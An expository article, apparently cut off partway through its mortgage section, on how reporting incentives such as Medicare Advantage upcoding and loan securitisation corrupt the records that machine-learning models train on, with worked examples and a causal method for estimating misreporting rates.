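# Learning norms from records shaped by strategic reporting incentives

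## How reporting incentives enter records and then models

Machine-learning models, which are programs that find patterns in past cases and apply them to new ones, increasingly learn from records that people wrote for their own purposes, such as diagnosis codes, exam grades, crime reports and pollution auditors' readings. The writers often had a stake in what they recorded. A diagnosis code can raise a clinic's payment, and a pass rate can decide whether a teacher keeps a job. When the writer gains from one entry over another, the record may reflect that incentive, and a model trained on it can learn the writer's habit as if it were a fact about the patient or the pupil. Systems that try to infer from human behaviour what people want or approve of may make a related mistake by treating the habit as evidence of what people value.

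A record is what someone wrote down, and the true state is what the record describes. For example, a diabetes code is a record, and whether the patient has diabetes is the true state. A reporting incentive is a reward or penalty that depends on the content of the record, whether or not that content is true. A norm is a standard that people think everyone should follow, which may differ from what they do and from what they record.

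People can respond to a reporting incentive either by changing only the record or by changing the true state, which makes the new record accurate. Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*, call the first response misreporting and the second genuine modification.

In practice, changes in conduct and changes in reporting come mixed. English hospitals in the 2000s had targets for how long emergency patients waited. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes how hospitals responded, drawing on a case study by Bevan and Hood. Some cancelled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency room, which presumably shortened waits there at the expense of the patients whose operations were cancelled. Some put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds, or kept patients queuing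 in ambulances. Official figures showed 90% of patients waiting less than four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey reported waits that short. Patients don't remember waiting times perfectly, so the 21-point gap is not a clean measure of misreporting. Still, a model trained on the official waiting times would have learned the 90% figure.

### Three ways a record goes wrong

Random errors are slips unrelated to the case or to any reward, such as a clerk hitting the wrong key. For a measured quantity such as weight, high and low errors tend to cancel over many records. Errors in yes-or-no codes may not cancel exactly, but if they affect sick and healthy patients at the same low rate, the most likely answer for each kind of patient stays the same. Errors that affect one class more often than the other are worse because, as *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) explains, they bias a model's estimates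 of the true outcome when its developers train it for accuracy.

Selective recording is a different fault, in which the true state enters the file only for some people. In the standard example, *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) looked for the items in a patient's electronic medical record that best predict a future stroke. Among the strongest predictors were accidental injury, a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy, none of which is a likely cause of stroke. Thomas and Uminsky explain that the model had found the people who use a lot of health care. The data recorded strokes only as billing codes, and a code appears only if the person could get to a doctor, chose to go, had the right tests and had someone add the code to the chart. Anyone who had a stroke but never reached a doctor therefore appeared in the data as a person without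 a stroke. Insurance, childcare, time off work and biased diagnosis all affect whether a stroke is recorded.

Nobody in that example needs to have lied. *Predicting with Proxies* (2018) found that medical coders entered the obesity code at very different rates for patients with similar body mass index (weight relative to height), but such differences do not prove that anyone lied.

Incentive-driven misreporting favors whichever entry pays, and it probably grows or shrinks with the payment. It also needs a different remedy from selective recording. Examining people who never visit a clinic would fill many of the gaps that selective recording leaves, but it would not stop a coder who is paid for each code from adding false ones.

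Social scientists anticipated this problem long before it affected machine learning. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, the psychologist Donald Campbell (1976) proposed what people now call Campbell's law. It says that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more the indicator will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal. In one of his examples, Chicago took elaborate precautions when counting votes and hardly any with the census, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right to, because votes had long decided jobs, money and power, while until recently almost nothing had depended on the census. On this view, how much depends on a record is a better guide to whether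 it can be trusted than how carefully officials guard it.

The second half of Campbell's law covers damage that can occur without false entries. Soviet factories with production targets set by weight made their heaviest items, such as the largest nails. The recorded tonnage could be accurate while the country ran short of small nails.

Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary policy, is closely related to Campbell's. In the early 1970s central banks targeted monetary measures that had moved steadily with inflation, and the relationships broke down. The economist Charles Goodhart drew a general lesson from this at a conference in Sydney in 1975. According to *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), his original wording was that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart meant it as a humorous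 throwaway line, according to a first-person account that a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018). The more familiar version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is Marilyn Strathern's from 1997. Campbell was writing about people corrupting a number and the work behind it, while Goodhart was writing about a correlation breaking down. A trained model consists largely of learned correlations, so both problems can affect it. Someone may have distorted the records before training, and people may change their behaviour once the model is used to make decisions.

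### A clinic with 190 codes

A hypothetical clinic has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a certain condition. The clinic enters the code for the condition in the records of all 100, and also in the records of 90 of the 900 patients who do not have it, because each code brings in money. Recorded prevalence is therefore 19%, while true prevalence is 10%, and 90 of the 190 codes (47%) are false.

That 47% is the misreporting rate, the share of records with a rewarded claim in which the claim is false. Zapzalka and colleagues write it as $P(X^* = 0 \mid X = 1)$, where $X$ is the recorded value and $X^*$ the true one. It is easy to confuse with two other figures for the same files, the share of healthy patients who receive a false code (only 10% here) and the nine-point gap between recorded and true prevalence.

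Someone who has only the files cannot compute any of them. The 190 codes would look the same if 190 patients were ill. Zapzalka and colleagues put this formally: the misreporting rate is not identifiable from the manipulated data alone, meaning that no quantity of such data would pin it down. Even a comparison with an honest clinic, where 10% of patients have the code, leaves the matter open, because the first clinic's patients might really be sicker. (Their own way round the problem uses events that the true condition causes and a false code does not.)

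Suppose a developer trains a model to predict the code, adjusting it until its predictions score well against the recorded answers. A common score is the squared difference between prediction and answer, averaged over patients. The simplest possible model gives every patient the same probability.

| Probability given to every patient | Average squared error against the codes | Average squared error against the true state |
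|---|---|---|
| 10% (the truth) | 0.162 | 0.090 |
| 19% (the codes) | 0.154 | 0.098 |

When predictions are scored against the clinic's codes, the false rate of 19% gets a lower, and therefore better, score than the true rate, so training pushes the model to 19%. A more capable model with access to symptoms would reproduce the same error in more detail. If the clinic picks its 90 false cases at random from its healthy patients, this model would give sick patients a near-certain probability of having the condition and healthy patients a 10% probability, which again averages 19% across all patients.

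Developers usually check a model on held-out records, which are data kept back from training. This can reveal that a model has only memorised its examples, but it cannot reveal the false codes, because the same coders wrote the held-out records under the same payment incentives. If a perfect diagnostician were tested on another 1,000 patients from this clinic, it would flag the 100 who are ill, disagree with the files about 90 others, and score 91%. A model that reproduced the coders' choices exactly would score 100%, and collecting more records from the clinic would only make this wrong ranking more certain.

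*A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning* (2020) compares the dependence to a chain of custody, because the results of such tests are only as meaningful as the underlying measurement. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) likewise warns that good performance on a stand-in for the outcome does not guarantee good performance on the outcome itself when the error between them is non-random. To expose the fault, the developer needs either a back-check, which is an independent second measurement of the same patients, or comparison data from a setting where the code pays little or nothing.

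False codes do more damage when they cluster. Say the clinic has two branches with the same true prevalence of 10%, and all 90 false codes come from the smaller one, which has 300 patients. That branch has 30 true codes and 90 false ones, so its recorded prevalence is 40%, compared with 10% at the other. A model given each patient's branch will predict that patients at the smaller one are four times as likely to be ill. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) describes the general pattern using diabetes, where survey data record diagnoses rather than the disease. If errors in diagnosis correlate with a predictor, the model's errors can too.

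The model might predict true risk better without the branch. It would then predict 19% for everyone, nine points too high. With the branch, it is exactly right for 700 patients but thirty points too high for 300, which makes its mean squared error against the true risk more than three times as large. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* derives conditions under which leaving a factor out is guaranteed to improve predictions of the true outcome. Testing on held-out codes would instead favor keeping the branch, because it helps predict the codes. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models* finds that developers can do better than dropping the factor if they model the recording process explicitly, but that requires sufficient knowledge of how the data were produced, which coders with something to hide will not volunteer.

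### Distorted inputs, labels and demonstrations

So far, the code has been the label, the answer that the model is trained to predict. A distorted label makes the model wrong about its target, with errors in the direction that the reporting incentive rewarded.

A model can also use the same code as an input for predicting something else. Suppose the condition really adds $1,000 a year to a patient's treatment costs, and an insurer's model uses the code to predict those costs. Only 100 of the 190 coded patients incur the extra $1,000, so the model learns that the code adds about $526 a year. This harms honest clinics, because their coded patients all have the condition and the model predicts only about half of the extra cost.

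A demonstration is an example of human behaviour from which a system learns how to act. If a developer trains a system on the clinic's files to write the codes itself, the coders' entries become demonstrations, and a system that imitates them accurately will enter the code for about one healthy patient in ten. It will then produce new false records, not just wrong estimates. If the clinic runs the system in both branches without identifying the branch in its input, the honest branch will start to misreport too, and the next model will train on those records. Mullainathan and Obermeyer warned in general terms that algorithms built on badly measured health data can "reproduce and even magnify existing errors in human judgment".

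### What people do, record and endorse

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people want or approve of from their behaviour, choices or feedback, so that an AI system can act on it. One technique is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a numerical description of how good each outcome is for an agent, and trains the agent by trial and error to score highly on it. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from behaviour and estimates a reward function that would make that behaviour sensible.

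In the case of the clinic's coder, the method has to explain 190 codes. A reward function based on money fits them, and so does one based on accuracy, provided the learner assumes that the coder believes all 190 patients are ill. The codes alone do not favour either explanation, a problem that has its own formal theory. Even if the learner settles on money, it has explained only why the coder acted, and not what the coder thinks a coder ought to do.

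A learner could extract what this clinic's staff do, what they record, or what they endorse. The staff treat 100 people for the condition but record 190 cases. They may well endorse the rule that a code belongs only to a patient who has the condition, and most of them would probably say so in private. That rule is the norm, and it doesn't appear in the files.

People's behaviour can also be a misleading sign of what they endorse, even when nobody has to report it. Google once used hours spent on YouTube as a measure of how happy viewers were with its videos. Thomas and Uminsky report the view of Guillaume Chaslot, a former engineer there, that this rewarded conspiracy theories, because people who believe the rest of the media is lying keep watching. Those viewers did choose to watch, but they may not have approved of what they were watching overall.

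Campbell describes a school programme in Texarkana in which all three diverged. Outside contractors taught children who had fallen behind, and were paid according to each pupil's gain on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to particular questions on the final test. When an outside evaluator uncovered this, they replied that the agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that test. A system that learned the purpose of teaching from the contract and the scores would have learned the same goal. Most people thought the contractors' conduct was a scandal, and that reaction reveals the norm.

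Incentives can also shape the answers people give when a learner asks what they endorse. Campbell expected that once respondents knew how officials would use an opinion survey, local political organisations would campaign for particular answers, as they do for votes.

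## Upcoding: diagnosis codes in Medicare Advantage

The invented clinic has a real counterpart in Medicare, the US federal programme that insures people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. Members can stay in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, or join a private plan through Medicare Advantage, where the government pays an insurer a monthly sum to cover their care. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC) reviews the private plans for Congress every year. According to its report *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), 55% of eligible members had a private plan in 2025, and the government will pay those plans a projected $615 billion in 2026.

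The amount an insurer receives for a member depends partly on the diagnoses it submits. Upcoding means submitting more diagnoses, or more serious ones, than the member's health warrants.

### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

A flat fee per member would reward insurers for signing up healthy people and avoiding sick ones. Risk adjustment is meant to prevent this by raising payments for members who are likely to cost more. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, calculates the adjustment using data on people in traditional Medicare, because it has both their diagnoses and their bills. It sorts thousands of diagnosis codes into broader condition categories, such as metastatic cancer or malnutrition, and fits a model that predicts a person's spending next year from age, sex and this year's categories. The model's weight for each category reflects how much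 more people with that condition cost.

CMS then applies those weights to members of private plans. A member's risk score is the sum of the weights for the categories the insurer submitted, and the payment is roughly a base amount multiplied by that score. Suppose, in round numbers, that the base is $12,000 a year and a condition has a weight of 0.3. One code for that condition brings the insurer another $3,600 a year, even if the patient never needs treatment for it.

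The payment system rests on the assumption, described in *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers*, that a private-plan member with a given set of diagnoses is as ill as a person in traditional Medicare with the same set. False codes break this assumption, and accurate codes can too. If doctors in traditional Medicare record heart failure mostly when it is bad enough to need treatment, the payment weight for it reflects the cost of bad cases. An insurer that screens all its members and finds many mild cases gets the same weight for each. The government then pays too much even though the insurer's records are accurate, so an estimate of overpayment is not an estimate of misreporting.

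### How much extra coding there is

*Upcoding* (Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton, 2020) looks at whole local markets because private-plan members might really be sicker. When people in a county move from traditional Medicare to private plans, the overall health of the county's elderly population should stay about the same. If its average risk score rises, the most likely cause is a change in how diagnoses are recorded. For example, if the private share of a county rises by ten percentage points and its average score rises by 0.6%, the scores of the people who moved must have risen by about 6%, since they are a tenth of the population.

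Geruso and Layton estimated that private-plan members have risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have in traditional Medicare. Their design accounts for differences in who joins private plans, but it can't separate false codes from real illnesses that a doctor in traditional Medicare would have left unrecorded, because both raise a county's average risk score.

The latest official estimate has the same limit. MedPAC projects that the government will spend $76 billion more on private-plan members in 2026 than it would have spent on them in traditional Medicare, which is 14% more. It attributes $22 billion of this to coding. A larger share, $57 billion, comes from favourable selection, meaning that people who cost less than their risk scores predict are likelier to join private plans. (The two figures add up to more than $76 billion because, without them, private plans would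 cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare.)

The $22 billion is what remains after CMS corrects for higher coding in private plans. MedPAC projects that these plans' risk scores will be about 10% higher in 2026 than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. CMS cuts all private scores by 5.9%, the legal minimum, which leaves a gap of about 4%. A uniform cut is a poor fit because insurers' coding varies so much. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans whose extra coding was smaller than the cut, while eight insurers coded more than 20% above traditional Medicare.

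The industry disputes these figures. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by leaders of CMS that puts the extra coding at only 1.5% to 2%. Buck compares this with MedPAC's 10%, which is the gap before the statutory cut, but does not say whether the lower figure is also from before the cut, which heavily affects how far apart the two estimates are. Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026), in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*, discuss new estimates by Albanese and colleagues, who argue that recent reforms are likely to reduce the problem significantly. CMS has just finished phasing in a new version of the payment model designed to be less sensitive to coding, and MedPAC also credits the new version with narrowing the gap. Adler and colleagues want research on how insurers respond to it, which seems wise, since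 insurers can learn which codes it pays for.

None of these numbers measures the rate of misreporting. MedPAC calls the extra coding "coding intensity", a term that covers thorough documentation as well as fraud, and MedPAC concedes that the available data are often not enough to separate the causes.

### Audits and the insurers' reply

Auditors can check a diagnosis code against the patient's medical chart. In September 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services published audits of plans run by the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare and Humana. Healthcare Dive's *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (2026) reports a total of almost $180 million in overcharges for 2020 and 2021, which it attributes to the plans exaggerating members' health needs. *HHS OIG* (Chastain, 2026), a post on the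 political blog Legal Insurrection, puts HumanaChoice's share at $131 million, which would leave a little under $50 million for UnitedHealthcare.

HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes* (2025) examined a Humana plan in Louisiana. According to Becker's, in *Humana received $10.5M in Medicare Advantage overpayments, OIG audit finds*, the charts did not support 218 of the 240 sampled codes, or 91%. The inspector general sampled diagnoses with a high risk of miscoding, so this rate is a poor guide to the plan's codes in general. Many of the errors were past conditions that providers had documented and that were then submitted to the government as current. Some of these mistakes may have been honest, but they raise the insurer's payment, while missed diagnoses lower it, so the insurer has more reason to look for missed diagnoses than for obsolete ones.

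Humana rejected all the findings of that audit. A spokesperson told Becker's that the inspector general's findings are not final determinations by CMS, and that Humana wants CMS to audit every plan every year with the right methodology. Critics accuse HouseCalls, UnitedHealth's programme of home visits to members, of producing inflated diagnoses. *External audit of UnitedHealth senior home visits finds most diagnoses supported* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that, according to UnitedHealth, an external review found support in patients' medical records for almost 97% of the diagnoses from these visits. This figure and the inspector general's finding that 91% of the codes it sampled were unsupported can both be right, since they come from different companies and the inspector general sampled suspect codes.

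Some cases go beyond poor documentation. The Villages Health, a provider in Florida, agreed to a $542 million settlement in August 2026. The Justice Department says the company made up diagnosis codes for Medicare Advantage patients from 2020 to 2024 (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Humana-owned Villages Health agrees to $542M settlement for overbilling Medicare*). Humana bought the company in 2025.

The insurers' general defence is that they find and treat more real illness. Private plans may offer screening, wellness benefits and care at home, which can find conditions that a busy doctor in traditional Medicare would not record. MedPAC accepts that doctors in traditional Medicare may not report every diagnosis. But the *MedPAC June 2026 Report to Congress Detailed Summary* (2026) puts private plans' spending on medical services at 15% to 18% below what traditional Medicare would have spent. This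 is somewhat hard to reconcile with the claim that they treat more illness, although a plan could also spend less by cutting waste.

A chart audit cannot settle this argument, because the chart can also be wrong. If a nurse on a home visit writes down a condition that the patient does not have, the code will still match the chart.

### Detecting false codes by their missing effects

Zapzalka and colleagues check diagnosis codes against deaths, which are evidence from outside the insurers' paperwork. Metastatic cancer makes a person more likely to die within the year, so if an insurer gives the code for it to healthy people, the coded group will have a lower death rate than a group of real cancer patients would. The size of this gap indicates how many of the codes are false.

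Suppose that, at the clinic with 190 codes, patients with the condition have a 30% risk of dying within the year and patients without it have a 10% risk. The true effect of the condition is then 20 percentage points.

| Group | Patients | Expected deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded, with the condition | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Coded, without the condition | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| All coded patients | 190 | 39 | 20.5% |
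| Patients without a code | 810 | 81 | 10% |

Someone who sees only the codes will find a death rate of 20.5% with the code and 10% without it, an apparent effect of about 10.5 points. The true effect is 20 points, so the false codes have diluted it by 9.5 points, or 47%, which is the share of codes that are false.

The general formula is

$$MR = \frac{\tau' - \tau}{\delta'}$$

where $MR$ is the misreporting rate. The apparent effect of the code is $\tau$, the difference in death rates between coded and uncoded patients of the same age, sex and medical history, averaged over the kinds of patients who have the code. The true effect of the condition for those same kinds of patients is $\tau'$, which the analyst has to estimate from comparison data. The comparison data also supply $\delta'$, which is the true effect averaged over the kinds of patients who do not have the code. In the example,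 $\tau$ is 10.5 points and the other two are both 20.

The two averages differ when a condition is more dangerous for some people than for others. For example, it may raise the risk of death more at 85 than at 65, and coded patients may be older. When a healthy person is falsely coded, the average loses the effect the condition would have had on that person, so the right divisor is the average effect it would have on healthy people. If every sick patient has a code, everyone without a code is healthy, and the uncoded patients can represent all healthy patients.

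To estimate these quantities, Zapzalka and colleagues train one machine-learning model on the suspect data and another on the comparison data. Each model predicts death from the code and the patient's characteristics. They run each model on the same patient twice, with the code switched on and then off, and treat the difference in predicted risk as the code's effect for that patient. They then average these effects over the relevant group.

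### What the method assumes

The formula holds only if every patient who has the condition also has the code, which is plausible when the insurer is paid for the code. The formula allows the insurer to enter false codes, or to change how many members have the condition by acting on the condition or its causes, for instance by giving out free gym memberships. Zapzalka and colleagues also make the usual assumptions of causal inference. The analyst must have data on everything that affects both the condition and the risk of death. Each kind of patient must appear both with and without the condition, and the outcome seen in ill patients must be the outcome that the illness produces.

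Two further assumptions are riskier. Zapzalka and colleagues' causal diagrams imply that insurers pick the recipients of false codes at random from members without the condition. An insurer trying to avoid suspicion would choose frail people, because the diagnosis looks believable in them. Suppose the clinic gives its 90 false codes to healthy patients whose risk of death is 15%, while the average for all healthy patients stays at 10%. If the data don't include frailty, the apparent effect rises to about 13.5 points and the formula gives an estimate that is too low, 33% instead of 47%.

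The remaining assumption is that the condition has the same effect on death in the private plan as in the comparison data, for patients with the same characteristics. If this assumption fails, the error can run in the opposite direction. For example, if a clinic with 100 true codes treats the condition so well that the risk of death falls from 30% to 20%, the apparent effect falls to 10 points, and the formula returns a misreporting rate of 50% when the true rate is zero. The formula would also be wrong if the 90 doubtful patients really had the condition, in an early form that did not yet raise their risk of dying. The table of deaths would be identical to the one above, and the formula would return 47%.

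These two cases are close to what the insurers say about themselves. The method separates false codes from prevention, which changes who has a condition. It is much less reliable at separating false codes from early detection and better treatment, which change how deadly the recorded condition is.

The formula divides by the true effect, so the estimate is less precise when that effect is small. If the condition raised the risk of death by 2 percentage points instead of 20, a half-point error in measuring the apparent effect would move the estimated misreporting rate by 25 percentage points. Zapzalka and colleagues therefore recommend using the consequence that the condition influences most strongly.

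### The test on Medicare records

Zapzalka and colleagues first tested the method on simulated loan applications, where they knew the true misreporting rate. They took the age, sex, education and marital status of 30,000 real credit-card customers and simulated jobs, false claims of employment and defaults. The method recovered this rate even when they varied how many applicants had really found work. Because they built the simulation to satisfy their assumptions, the result shows that the calculation works but leaves open whether Medicare satisfies those assumptions.

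The real test used records from 2018 and 2019. The comparison data came from 868,255 people who stayed in traditional Medicare. The suspect data came from 166,539 people who spent 2018 in traditional Medicare and switched to a private plan in 2019. The analyst must account for each patient's earlier illnesses, but a private insurer might have inflated those records as well. Using switchers avoids this problem because their earlier diagnoses were recorded before the private insurer was involved. The outcome was death in 2019.

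No one knows the true misreporting rate in these data, so Zapzalka and colleagues checked their method on diagnoses that do not affect payment. An insurer gains nothing by inventing these diagnoses, so a sound method should estimate a rate near zero. The results below are for conditions that at least 1% of switchers had and that substantially raise the risk of death. Each interval gives the range of rates reasonably compatible with the data.

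| Diagnosis | Raises payment | Estimated misreporting rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delirium and encephalopathy | No | −1.1% | −10.1% to 6.4% |
| Fluid or air around the lungs | No | −1.8% | −7.4% to 1.2% |
| Metastatic cancer and acute leukaemia | Yes | 14.8% | 3.2% to 24.8% |
| Malnutrition | Yes | 16.5% | 5.4% to 24.1% |
| Heart or lung failure and shock | Yes | 4.4% | 1.4% to 14.6% |
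| Artificial openings for feeding or elimination | Yes | −1.7% | −10.9% to 16.9% |
| Sepsis and shock | Yes | 14.7% | −0.6% to 19.2% |
| Acute kidney failure | Yes | 2.7% | −3.1% to 13.3% |
| Paralysis of one side of the body | Yes | 21.4% | 2.6% to 31.1% |
| Heart attack | Yes | 8.7% | −3.9% to 19.8% |

The estimated rate of false codes is near zero for both unpaid diagnoses and clearly above zero for four of the eight paid ones. The malnutrition result fits an older suspicion, because private plans had long reported that diagnosis unusually often and CMS later dropped it from the payment model. But the intervals are wide, with the cancer estimate ranging from one false code in thirty to one in four, and two unpaid diagnoses provide only a limited check.

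That check is evidence against one innocent explanation, that private plans simply give better care overall. If they did, the unpaid conditions should have become less deadly too, and the method would have returned positive rates for them. The check is weaker evidence against early detection, because an insurer has every reason to search hardest for the conditions that raise its payments. A plan that looks for malnutrition will find mild cases, but metastatic cancer has few mild cases, so its 14.8% rate is better evidence of false codes than the slightly higher rate for malnutrition.

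Counting codes would not have revealed this misreporting. About 2.0% of patients who switched to Medicare Advantage had the malnutrition code, compared with 2.5% of those who stayed in traditional Medicare, and the cancer code was also rarer among switchers. The main comparison covered four diagnoses, two that raise payments to insurers and two that don't. A method that compared how often similar patients received each code gave negative misreporting rates for all four. Another method, which compared death rates without adjusting for age and earlier illness, gave high rates for all four, including the two that don't raise payments.

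Anomaly detection did no better. In this standard approach to detecting fraud, a program learns what genuine cases look like and flags the ones that look odd. Zapzalka and colleagues trained the program on patients in traditional Medicare who had the diagnosis, and it gave about the same misreporting rate for every diagnosis and every insurer. A healthy 80-year-old with a false cancer code does not look odd, because many real cancer patients have the same age and history and also survive the year. False codes show up only in averages over thousands of patients, so the causal method can estimate an insurer's misreporting rate but cannot identify individual false codes.

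Zapzalka and colleagues also analysed the cancer and leukaemia category separately for each of the four largest insurers and for all the smaller ones pooled together. Two of these five groups had rates significantly above zero. All of these figures are for people in their first year with a private plan, and the rates for longer-standing members could be higher or lower.

### Ranking insurers without measuring the rate

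An auditor deciding which insurers to investigate first may need only a ranking, not each insurer's rate of upcoding. In *Who's Gaming the System?*, Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024) try to find the worst offenders by modeling each insurer's unwillingness to game the payment model as a number. They prove that the order of the insurers is identifiable from the data, although each insurer's number can only be narrowed to a range. To rank the insurers, they compare them as a medical trial compares treatments, estimating how often each would enter a diagnosis code for the same population of patients.

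The ranking requires no data on deaths and no honest comparison group, but it does require a stronger assumption about the insurers. Zapzalka and colleagues point out that Chang's team does not distinguish misreporting from genuine modification, so an insurer that really found more illness would rise in the ranking along with one that invented it. A high rank is therefore a reason to review an insurer's patient charts, but it does not establish misreporting.

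That may be enough for the regulator. CMS checks private plans mainly by auditing small samples of members, and *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* proposes ranking contracts by coding intensity so that auditors can start with the most extreme. CMS could usefully combine the two approaches, first using the ranking to choose insurers and then using an estimate from deaths to judge whether their extra codes are real.

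### Whether traditional Medicare is clean

Both the payment model and the causal method use traditional Medicare as the baseline for honest reporting. Zapzalka and colleagues state that there is no incentive to misreport there. That is broadly true of the codes a family doctor enters at an office visit, but not of the codes hospitals report.

Medicare stopped paying hospitals for treating certain conditions that patients acquire during their stay, such as some infections, but it still pays if the patient arrived with the infection. A hospital can therefore protect its income by recording an infection that began on the ward as present on admission. Bastani, Goh and Bayati (2015), in *Evidence of Strategic Upcoding in Medicare Claims Data*, looked for this by comparing states with different rules on reporting medical harm. Such rules might well change how many hospital-acquired infections a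 hospital reports, but they have no obvious bearing on how many patients arrive with an infection. If states with a higher recorded rate of one have a lower recorded rate of the other, relabelling is a likely explanation.

Bastani and colleagues estimated that hospitals relabel more than 11,000 infections a year in this way, costing Medicare $200 million, or roughly $18,000 each. They also concluded that larger penalties alone may not reduce infections and could make matters worse. Larger penalties give hospitals more reason to relabel infections, and staff can no longer use the relabelled records to spot a problem on the ward. They recommended better-targeted audits and better reporting systems.

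This shows that some hospitals have a reason to misreport in traditional Medicare, but it has only a limited effect on the estimates for private insurers. Zapzalka and colleagues' calculation depends on whether the patient had the condition, and the relabelled infections are real, although the hospital has falsified when they began. The way traditional Medicare pays for hospital stays is a more direct threat to the estimates, since a more serious diagnosis can move a patient into a better-paid group. In *Medicare Upcoding and Hospital Ownership*, Silverman and Skinner (2004) found that hospitals, especially for-profit ones, had shifted pneumonia patients into the highest-paying group. Sepsis and malnutrition, which both appear in the table above, can also raise the payment for a stay.

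Suppose that, in the clinic example, 10% of the codes in the baseline data are also false. The condition then appears to raise the risk of death in the baseline by 18 points instead of 20, and the formula returns about 42% for the clinic instead of 47%. If the baseline had the same share of false codes as the clinic, the formula would return zero. So false codes in traditional Medicare make private insurers look more honest than they are, because the method measures only how much worse they are than the baseline.

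Missing codes have a less predictable effect. If doctors in traditional Medicare record a condition only in their sickest patients, the baseline will exaggerate how deadly it is, and private insurers that code honestly will appear to be upcoding. The baseline population is also shrinking, since more than half of eligible members have left traditional Medicare, and MedPAC warns that those who remain may become less representative of the rest.

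### AI tools that write the codes

Software now does part of the coding. Some programs assign codes to a visit without a human coder, some help doctors write their notes, and some draft the notes from audio of the consultation. In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents a group of health insurers, published research that estimated the cost of AI-backed billing tools at about $942 million over two years. The association's main argument, LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, is that spending rose without the increase in treatment it would expect if patients had really become sicker. The tools' makers reply that doctors have under-documented illness for years and the software is correcting this, and they blame the billing system rather than the AI.

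In Medicare Advantage, insurers say that extra codes reflect better documentation. In this case, insurers are paying the bills, and the companies on the other side have adopted the same defence.

The association's argument resembles that of Zapzalka and colleagues, except that it uses treatment rather than death to test whether a diagnosis is real. Treatment is a weaker test because a doctor may already have been treating a patient's heart failure without recording it. If the software then adds the code, spending goes up and treatment stays the same, which is what the companies say is happening.

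Inheritance is only one of several possible causes, which could act together. A tool trained on past claims may repeat past coders' false entries. A vendor might also tune its product to find the codes that pay most, and hospitals might choose the product that raises their income. Or the tool may read the notes more thoroughly than a tired human does. Neither the $942 million figure nor the vendors' reply isolates inheritance from these other causes, so on this evidence, the claim that AI coding tools inherit upcoding is an inference from how such models learn.

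An experiment could test whether a coding tool learns to upcode from private plans' claims. A developer could train one tool on those claims and an otherwise identical one on claims from traditional Medicare, give both the same notes, and have doctors who do not know which tool wrote which code examine the patients. If the tool trained on private claims produced more false codes, and only for diagnoses that raise payments, its training data would be the obvious cause. Traditional Medicare would be an imperfect control, because a tool trained on its hospital claims could learn to mark infections caught in the hospital as present on admission.

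Changes in the payment rules offer an easier test. Malnutrition diagnoses once raised payments to private plans, then stopped doing so. A tool that had learned from old claims to overuse the code would keep overusing it after the rule changed, at least until someone retrained it. A tool that its makers had tuned for revenue would shift to diagnoses that still raise payments.

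## Mortgage records and the default models trained on them

In 1997, American mortgage lenders usually kept their subprime loans (loans to people with recent credit trouble) and lost money when borrowers stopped paying. By 2006, they usually sold these loans, which greatly changed their incentives. Lenders still recorded the same facts about borrowers, but default models had learned so much from the lenders' old habits that one trained on the early records predicted only about a quarter of the defaults among loans made at the end of the period.

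### What a lender gains from knowing its borrowers

Securitisation means pooling loans and selling investors the right to the repayments. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) reports that lenders securitised about 30% of new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006.

Their explanation for what followed depends on the difference between hard and soft information. Hard information is anything an outsider can verify, such as a credit score or the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Soft information is what a loan officer learns by interviewing the borrower or reading the file closely, for example that the borrower may soon lose a job, or that the appraiser has inflated the price of the house. Soft information costs money to gather, and the officer cannot prove it to anyone else.

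Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and 20 of them will default. Interviews at $500 each would identify 15 of the 20. A lender that keeps its loans, and loses $50,000 on each default, spends $50,000 on interviews and avoids $750,000 in losses. It makes 85 loans, of which five default, a rate of 5.9%. If the lender sells every loan instead, investors pay the same price for each one, because they can see the credit score but not what happened in the interview. The lender would then gain nothing by turning away the 15 bad applicants, and would lose 15 sales. It stops interviewing and lends to all 100, and the default rate rises to 20%, although every credit score in the files is correct in both cases.

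Investors may well expect this and pay less for all the loans, as they do in Rajan and colleagues' formal model. The lower price does not restore the incentive to interview, because a careful lender still gets the same price as a careless one. In the model, efficient screening is possible only if the share of loans sold is below one threshold, and lending on hard information alone is possible only if the share is above another. The switch to hard information alone matters most for borrowers whose hard information is doubtful, because a lender would not have paid to interview someone with an excellent score anyway.

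Selling loans also creates a reporting incentive, because the price depends on the reported facts. Under the usual contract, investors could return a loan only if it defaulted within three months.

### A default model trained before the change

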